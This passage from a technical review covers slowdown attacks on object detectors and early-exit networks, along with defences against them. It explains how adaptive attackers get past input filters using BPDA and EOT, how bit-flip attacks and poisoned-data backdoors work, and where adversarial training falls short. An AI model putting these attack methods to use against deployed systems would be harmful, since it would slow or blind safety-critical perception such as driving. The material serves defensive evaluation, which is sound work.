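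| Network | Left by third exit: clean / attacked / attacked with DefQ | Efficacy: clean / attacked / attacked with DefQ |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 55% / 0% / 26% | 0.78 / 0.02 / 0.53 |
| ResNet-56 | 20% / 0% / 7% | 0.56 / 0.00 / 0.44 |
| MobileNet | 53% / 0% / 27% | 0.82 / 0.01 / 0.55 |

If a camera runs the VGG-16 layers up to the third exit and a server runs the rest, the camera normally sends 45% of its images to the server. Under attack, it sends all of them without DefQ and 74% with it. An efficacy of 0.53 means that an attacked image uses roughly twice as much computation as a clean one, compared with more than four times without DefQ.

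DefQ restored accuracy better than it restored speed. On VGG-16, it raised accuracy on attacked images from 13% to 72%, compared with 84% on clean images without the defence. On clean images, DefQ lowered accuracy by one to three percentage points and efficacy by at most 0.02 across the networks and thresholds tested.

Qiu and colleagues argue that DefQ needs no extra computation because cameras that produce JPEG files already do the same kind of rounding. They did not measure its running time or energy use on a camera. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 × 32 pixels, so each contains 16 blocks, and the same table may behave differently on full-size photographs.

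### When the attacker knows about the filter

None of the tests described so far used an attack designed to get past the filter. Qiu and colleagues argued that an attacker could not easily optimise through the rounding step. They believed that further methods of hiding the model's gradients would stop attackers who tried to work around the rounding, but they did not test this.

Gu and colleagues tested the idea with GateDrain, which makes a small network on a device send images to the cloud. They placed twelve filter settings in front of the network:

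- JPEG at three quality levels
- three reductions in the number of colour levels
- three amounts of random noise
- a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood
- random resizing and padding
- a median filter combined with fewer colour levels

They ran each setting on 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, first with an attack that ignored the filter and then with one that took it into account.

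| Condition | Images sent to the cloud |
|---|---|
| Clean images, no filter | 46.3% |
| Attack, no filter | 99.9% |
| Attack that ignores the filter, best setting (JPEG at quality 50) | 85.6% |
| Attack adapted to the filter, any of the twelve settings | At least 99.8% |

The filters gave little protection even against the attack that was not designed to get around them. One reason may be that compression and noise also make the small network less confident, and in this system low confidence triggers more computation. In an object detector, lower confidence usually sends fewer boxes to NMS, so a filter that degrades the image can save time while missing objects. This difference may help explain why JPEG looked much better in the EVADE tests.

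On clean images, the filters also lowered the small network's accuracy by up to 6.1 percentage points and raised the share sent to the cloud by up to 7.5 points. In the shared-server example from the previous section, a 7.5-point increase would raise the normal load from about 63% to 74% of the server's capacity, closer to the point where queues grow quickly.

### How attackers adapt

A fixed filter and the model behind it act as one larger model, so an attacker who knows both can optimise the image for the combination. Rounding pixel values makes this harder at first, because a slight change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same. The attacker's software then calculates that the change has no effect, and the result doesn't show which way to adjust the pixel.

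Attackers can avoid this problem with backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They run the real filter to see what the model would do, but assume that the filter leaves the image unchanged when they calculate how to adjust the pixels. This works well for mild filters because their output is close to their input. Filters that preserve accuracy also tend to be easy to approximate, because they must keep the image close to the original for the model to recognise the objects.

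Random filters require a different method. The attacker can't predict which resizing factor or noise pattern the software will choose, but can optimise for the average over many choices:

average over r of L(f(g_r(x + δ)))

Here x is the image, δ the perturbation, g_r the filter with random setting r, f the model and L a measure of the work the attacker wants to cause. This method is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Gu and colleagues averaged over eight random settings at each step of their attack. The attacker needs to know only the range of settings, not the one the software will choose for a particular image. A wider range makes the attack harder but also distorts clean images more.

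Without a filter, the attack in this test needed to change each colour value by only half a level out of 255 to send almost every image to the cloud. The filter tests allowed changes of up to eight levels, so a filter could remove much of the perturbation and the attack could still succeed.

These results come from a small classifier with a confidence threshold, and making a detector propose thousands of boxes may be harder. Earlier results for detectors are mixed. The Daedalus posters survived changes of viewpoint because Wang and colleagues used the same basic method, but training Groundswell on varied brightness recovered only about a third of the boxes it lost on darkened images. Nobody in these studies optimised a detector attack against random resizing, JPEG or PDM-Pure.

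An operator should therefore treat a filter as protection against ready-made perturbations and set time limits as if it will fail. It helps to combine the filter with an admission cap, because a working filter removes phantom boxes that might otherwise push real objects out of the capped list, and the cap still limits the work in NMS if an adapted attack gets through. The filter's running time has to count towards the deadline whether or not it stops the attack.

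### Attacks with nothing in the image to filter

All these filters are designed for attacks that change the image. A bit-flip attack changes the stored model instead, so even an unaltered photograph takes more computation to process. In *Bit Flip Induced Latency Attacks in Object Detection*, the attacker calculates which of the detector's parameters most strongly raise the scores of background boxes, finds new values for them, and identifies the bits that differ between the old and new values. The attacker considers only the 10 to 13 most significant bits of each parameter, because these change the value most.

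One altered weight can create phantom boxes throughout the image because the detector's final layer applies the same weights at every position. An attacker therefore needs to change only a few parameters. In the largest reported case, flipping 31 bits sent up to 38,000 candidates to non-maximum suppression (NMS) and raised the running time to 71.6 ms, 20.4 times its normal value.

This attack needs far more access than a printed pattern does. The attacker must know the model's architecture and parameters, have suitable test images, and run a malicious program on the victim's machine. Someone with that much access could also slow the detector by running other heavy programs, although an operator might notice those more easily.

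A backdoor planted through poisoned training data needs a trigger in the image, but a filter may not remove the trigger, which can be a sticker or an everyday object. JPEG compression and resizing can weaken faint pixel patterns, but a sticker large enough for the detector to recognise will often survive both. Qiu and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who alter the model from the threats that DefQ addresses.

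Gu and colleagues note that tampering with the training or the weights affects successive inputs and may survive further training. Limits on the compute-heavy step still work, because a cap on candidate boxes applies however the boxes were produced. An operator has to inspect the model to find the tampering itself. Regularly comparing a checksum of the weights in memory with one from a trusted copy would reveal flipped bits, but not a backdoor from poisoned training data, because the trusted copy would contain the same backdoor.

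## Training the model to resist slowdown

Adversarial training changes the detector's weights so that an attacker needs a larger perturbation to raise the scores of background boxes. During training, the software repeatedly attacks the model and corrects it each time. Filters and caps leave the weights as they were, so an image that gets past a filter can still create thousands of phantom boxes. The trained model has the same layers and runs at the same speed as before, but it is less accurate on ordinary images, especially driving scenes.

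### A minimisation over a maximisation

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that minimise the model's error L on labelled images. Adversarial training minimises the error on the worst version of each image that a small perturbation can produce:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y its labels, f_θ the model, δ the perturbation and ε the limit on its size. The part in brackets is the attack. For each image, the software calculates which pixel changes would raise the error, makes them, and repeats this for a few steps. It then adjusts the weights to lower the error on the attacked image.

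Chen and colleagues explain that an attacker can't calculate how each pixel affects a detector's running time, which also depends on scheduling and on whether data is already in the processor's cache. Their latency attack, Overload, raises box confidence instead of maximising running time directly. A defender also needs a substitute for running time, preferably one that the detector's training software already calculates.

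### Objectness as the stand-in

*Can’t Slow Me Down* introduces Underload, an adversarial training method for detectors that use NMS. It attacks the objectness loss, the part of YOLOv5's training error that measures how well the detector separates objects from background. For a box with objectness score C, this loss is

−ln(C) if the box should contain an object

−ln(1 − C) if it covers background

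A background box with a score of 0.01 has an objectness loss of about 0.01, which rises to 2.3 if an attack raises the score to 0.9. An attack therefore creates phantoms by raising this loss on background boxes, and lowering it during training suppresses them.

To check whether the objectness loss could stand in for Overload's objective, the researchers made a perturbation with each and compared the detector's outputs. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when the outputs point in the same direction, was between 0.875 and 0.95 across images. When they compared the classification loss with Overload's objective, it was between 0 and 0.2. The objectness loss isn't a perfect match because attacking it also lowers the scores of real objects, which doesn't slow NMS.

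YOLOv8 has no separate objectness score, but its class scores also indicate whether a box contains an object, so the researchers applied the method to YOLOv8 as well.

### Why the training concentrates on the background

When the researchers ran latency attacks step by step, phantom objects appeared in the background before they appeared on real objects. An attacker needs a smaller pixel change to add a phantom to an empty patch of road than to add one on top of a car.

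The scene also affects which phantoms are easiest to create. On a racetrack, an attack aimed at "car" produced more phantoms than one aimed at "boat", while on a beach the opposite was true. On a plain black image, the two were equally easy. The paper suggests that a defender who knows where the detector will operate could focus training on the most vulnerable classes.

Underload uses these findings by placing a mask over each labelled object and perturbing only the pixels outside the masks. This trains the detector to resist attacks on the background while leaving the objects unchanged, so it should lose less accuracy on clean images than if the whole image were perturbed.

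A larger mask leaves more of the image unperturbed, which improves clean accuracy but trains the detector less against phantoms. The researchers tried masks from 10% to 150% of the object's size on PASCAL VOC, the general photograph collection. Clean accuracy rose throughout this range, but accuracy under attack peaked at about 90%. They suspect that an attacker can hardly fit phantoms into a small masked area, and that the mask can therefore grow almost to the object's outline with little loss of robustness.

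### A stopping rule based on the hardware

Underload chooses the mask size according to how many boxes the device can process before its deadline, using the capacity formula discussed earlier. A faster device can tolerate more phantoms, so it can use a larger mask and keep more clean accuracy. The training repeats these steps:

1. Start from the original weights and train with the current mask size.
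2. Attack the trained model and find the average number of boxes entering NMS.
3. If the average is still below the device's capacity, change the mask size and train again.

For the third step, the published text describes shrinking the mask, but the pseudocode enlarges it. Enlarging makes more sense, because the number of boxes rises with the size of the mask and the loop ends when that number reaches capacity. But the loop then returns the model that reached or exceeded capacity, so an operator should keep the model from the previous iteration and use the corrected capacity formula.

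This training also needs roughly eight calculations per image instead of the usual one, because Underload makes four attack steps per image and each step needs one calculation for the pixels and another for the weights. The whole process starts again for each mask size. The researchers used a workstation with eight RTX 4090 graphics cards. An operator with several kinds of device would need a separate model for each, or one trained for the slowest.

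### How accurate the trained detectors were

The researchers trained small versions of YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 on the VOC and COCO datasets and on BDD, a collection of driving images. They attacked the models with Daedalus, Phantom Sponges and Overload. The table shows mean average precision for YOLOv5s, where a detection must overlap the labelled object with an IoU of at least 0.5 to count as correct.

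| Condition | VOC | COCO | BDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, ordinary training | 73.3% | 51.3% | 50.7% |
| Clean, Underload | 68.9% | 43.6% | 34.6% |
| Phantom Sponges, ordinary training | 7.5% | 8.8% | 7.6% |
| Phantom Sponges, Underload | 61.3% | 36.9% | 25.1% |
| Overload, ordinary training | 4.5% | 7.9% | 4.7% |
| Overload, Underload | 53.3% | 36.7% | 26.5% |

On VOC, Underload raised accuracy under Phantom Sponges from 7.5% to 61.3%, and the paper's text emphasises that this cost only 4.4 points of clean accuracy. That is the smallest loss among the nine combinations of detector and dataset. These are all nine, in percentage points:

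| Detector | VOC | COCO | BDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 7.3 | 10.7 | 12.1 |
| YOLOv5s | 4.4 | 7.7 | 16.1 |
| YOLOv8s | 9.9 | 12.0 | 14.1 |

The average loss is 10.5 points. The largest is 16.1 points, for YOLOv5s on BDD, where the detector loses almost a third of its original score. A car with this detector would have the lower score on every journey, whether or not anyone attacked it. If *Latency NMS Attacks* is right that the delays usually stay within what applications can tolerate, 16.1 points is a lot to lose to prevent them.

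### Comparison with two earlier defences

The paper compares Underload with two other forms of adversarial training, neither designed for latency attacks. The multi-task domain defence (MTD) uses the fact that the parts of a detector's training loss affect robustness differently. The objectness-oriented defence (OOD) trains on attacks against the objectness loss, as Underload does, but without a mask.

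The comparison with OOD therefore gives a rough measure of how much the mask helps. For YOLOv5s on VOC, Underload's clean accuracy was 13 points higher than OOD's, at 68.9% against 55.9%. On BDD, a dataset of driving images, it was only 0.8 points higher. The mask seems to help less there, probably because BDD contains many small vehicles and pedestrians, so the masks cover little of the image and both methods perturb nearly all of it.

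*Can't Slow Me Down* claims accuracy gains under attack of up to 8 to 10 percentage points over the two earlier defences. Compared with the better of the two in each test, the gain was that large only for YOLOv3 on VOC, under the Daedalus and Phantom Sponges attacks. For YOLOv5s on COCO, it was 0.1 to 0.4 points.

MTD did slightly better than Underload in a few tests. The main experiments used an NMS overlap threshold of 0.60. At 0.45, the more usual threshold for YOLO, the supplement to *Can't Slow Me Down* reports 50.9% for MTD and 50.5% for Underload under the Daedalus attack.

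### The effect on speed

On the Jetson Orin NX, Underload raised the speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second, reducing the time per frame from about 77 to 23 ms. The supplement to *Can’t Slow Me Down* also reports times for detectors converted to TensorRT. Under Overload, the trained YOLOv5s took 19.9 ms per frame on the Orin NX, while the untrained one took 87.7 ms. On the slower Xavier NX, training cut the time from 418.5 to 31.0 ms, which met a 33.3 ms deadline.

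The trained detector took almost the same time on attacked images as on clean ones, which suggests that any remaining phantoms were too few to slow NMS noticeably.

Training YOLOv8s to resist slowdown saved very little time, because Overload added only 3.5 ms to the standard model on the Orin NX. An operator concerned only with delay may therefore do better to replace YOLOv5s with a standard YOLOv8s. Under attack, it was nearly as fast as the trained YOLOv5s, at 21.7 ms. It also scored 82.5% on clean VOC images, compared with the trained model's 68.9%. A stronger attack on YOLOv8s could narrow that advantage.

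The better reason to train YOLOv8s to resist slowdown is that it stays more accurate during an attack. Under the Overload attack, its accuracy on VOC was 66.5% with this training and 7.7% without it. Limiting the number of boxes could not recover this much accuracy if the phantom objects had higher scores than the real ones.

### Whether the attacks were adapted to the trained model

These results depend on which model the attacker used to make the test perturbations. An attacker with white-box access would use the trained detector's weights to make new perturbations that target any remaining weaknesses. A perturbation made for the original detector might fail simply because the weights had changed, just as perturbations made for one size of YOLOv5 fail on another. *Can't Slow Me Down* does not state which detector was used to make its test perturbations.

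The training attacks were much weaker than the test attacks. During training, no colour value changed by more than one level out of 255, while the test perturbations had a total strength of 70, or about 16 levels per colour value if spread evenly over a 640 × 640 image. The detectors may have learned to withstand much larger changes than those used in training, but a mismatch between the perturbations and the trained weights could also explain part of the result. Accuracy fell as the attacks got stronger, but this doesn't rule out a mismatch, because even a badly matched perturbation can reduce accuracy if it is large enough.

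Gu and colleagues count Underload among the defences that nobody has tested against an adaptive latency attack. Such an attack could use many more than four steps. It could also perturb the objects themselves, since the mask leaves those pixels unperturbed during training. Creating phantoms there takes a larger perturbation, but a bus that fills a third of the frame has room for many.

### Stronger perturbations

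The supplement to *Can’t Slow Me Down* gives the accuracy of YOLOv5s on VOC at five attack strengths. The figures below are for Overload.

| Attack strength | Ordinary training | Underload |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71.8% | 68.6% |
| 20 | 66.1% | 68.6% |
| 30 | 51.2% | 68.4% |
| 50 | 17.1% | 59.3% |
| 70 | 4.5% | 53.3% |

At an attack strength of 10, the trained detector is less accurate than the ordinary one, because the attack has little effect and training has lowered accuracy on clean images. From 30 onwards, the trained detector is clearly more accurate. But its accuracy falls by 15 points between 30 and 70, with no sign of levelling off. The test ends at 70, so it doesn't show how the detector would perform against a stronger attack.

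A physical attacker could easily exceed that strength. If a printed patch changes every colour value it covers by half of the full range, a square of 81 × 81 pixels has a strength of

0.5 × √(3 × 81²) ≈ 70

That square covers only 1.6% of a 640 × 640 image. A larger or higher-contrast patch would be outside the tested range. It would also concentrate the changes in one place, while the training spread small changes across the background.

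### Why an average is not an upper limit

Even if the robustness holds against an adapted attack, the stopping rule controls only the average number of boxes. Take the example machine from the deadline calculation, which can process 4,000 boxes in the 20 ms available for NMS. Suppose that 95% of attacked frames send 500 boxes to NMS and the other 5% send 20,000:

0.95 × 500 + 0.05 × 20,000 = 1,475 boxes

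The average is far below 4,000, so the model passes. But one frame in 20 takes 420 ms in NMS, which at 30 frames per second would mean one or two such frames every second.

The average also hides some of the delay, because the time grows faster than the number of boxes. NMS takes about 3.7 ms for 1,475 boxes, but the average time over all these frames is

0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 420 ≈ 21.7 ms

Even the average time now exceeds the 20 ms available, so an operator should look at the slowest attacked frames in a test. The published results give a single time for each device and condition, so they don't show how much individual frames varied.

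A stronger attack after deployment can also produce more boxes than the rule allows for, because the rule measures the boxes under the mild, masked attack used in training.

Capping the number of candidate boxes that enter NMS would limit the computation on frames where the trained detector still produces many phantom boxes. Training would also make the cap less likely to exclude real objects, because the detector would produce fewer high-scoring phantoms. The combination is promising, but *Can't Slow Me Down* did not test it.

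The tracker and any models that run after the detector would still need their own limits, because Underload's stopping rule is based only on NMS and all three attacks in the tests target NMS.

### Training networks with early exits

A classifier with early exits presents a different problem, because each exit must predict the correct class with enough confidence to stop the computation. For example, if an exit requires a confidence of 0.9 but assigns only 0.6 to the correct class on an attacked image, the prediction is right but the image continues to the next layers.

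Standard adversarial training uses attacks designed to cause wrong answers, which usually make the exits confident in the wrong class rather than unsure. Hong and colleagues found that two such attacks on ResNet-56 raised efficacy, a measure of how early images exit the network, from 0.52 to 0.70 and 0.82. Training on these images teaches the network to correct such mistakes, but rarely exposes it to attacks designed to lower its confidence.

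They therefore also tried a simple adaptation, training the network on DeepSloth's own perturbations. Neither version protected well enough against slowdowns. This may be partly because the first exits come after only a few layers, so they have less capacity to learn both ordinary and attacked images.

### NEO-KD and the accuracy of each exit

Later work on adversarial training for these networks has concentrated on correct answers. *NEO-KD* (2023) uses knowledge distillation, in which one set of predictions serves as the training target for another. It adds two targets to the usual adversarial training:

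- On an attacked image, each exit learns to match the average prediction that it and its immediate neighbours give for the clean image.
- Each exit also learns from its own clean prediction, but with only some of the wrong classes included. The software divides the wrong classes among the exits, so that they share fewer mistakes.

All the exits share layers, so a perturbation made for one often fools the others. The second target addresses this by having each exit keep the correct class and only some of the wrong ones. With ten classes and three exits, each exit keeps three of the nine wrong classes.

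The paper tested MSDNet with three exits on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy under an attack that maximises the average error across all exits.

| Training | Exit 1 | Exit 2 | Exit 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 38.00% | 41.42% | 40.70% | 40.04% |
| NEO-KD | 41.67% | 45.38% | 45.54% | 44.20% |

These figures come from running every image to every exit, so they don't show how many images would meet the confidence threshold for leaving early. The tests also used attacks designed to cause wrong answers rather than delays.

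The second target could still make slowdowns harder. Suppose a clean image gets a probability of 0.7 for the correct class, with the rest spread evenly over nine wrong classes. Keeping only three of those leaves 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8, and after rescaling, the correct class gets

0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875

The exit thus learns to classify an attacked image more confidently than it classified the clean one. A separate test would be needed to determine whether this effect holds under an attack like DeepSloth.

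NEO-KD may be more immediately useful alongside a fixed limit on depth, which forces the model to classify some images at an earlier exit. If an attacker also tries to make those classifications wrong, the accuracy of each exit under attack matters.

### Language models and token pruning

There has been little work on training vision models specifically to resist slowdowns. The September 2026 survey by Gu and colleagues lists only two defences under robust training. One is Underload, and the other is for BERT language models with early exits.

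The BERT method fine-tunes the model on sentences in which about 20% of the words have been swapped or replaced with synonyms. An attack had pushed the average exit to layer 11.49, and the training brought it back to between 6.1 and 6.4, no later than for normal text. The training also lowered ordinary accuracy by 8 to 18 percentage points. The same survey describes an audit of three other early-exit mechanisms for language models, in which adversarial training failed and cleaning up the input text worked better. Success against one attack on one kind of model is therefore weak evidence that such training would protect other networks, particularly image classifiers.

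SlowFormer tested standard adversarial training on vision transformers that drop tokens and found that it partly reduced the success of its universal patch attack. This result doesn't establish protection against the DeSparsify attacks, because a pasted patch is a narrower threat than a separate perturbation for every image.
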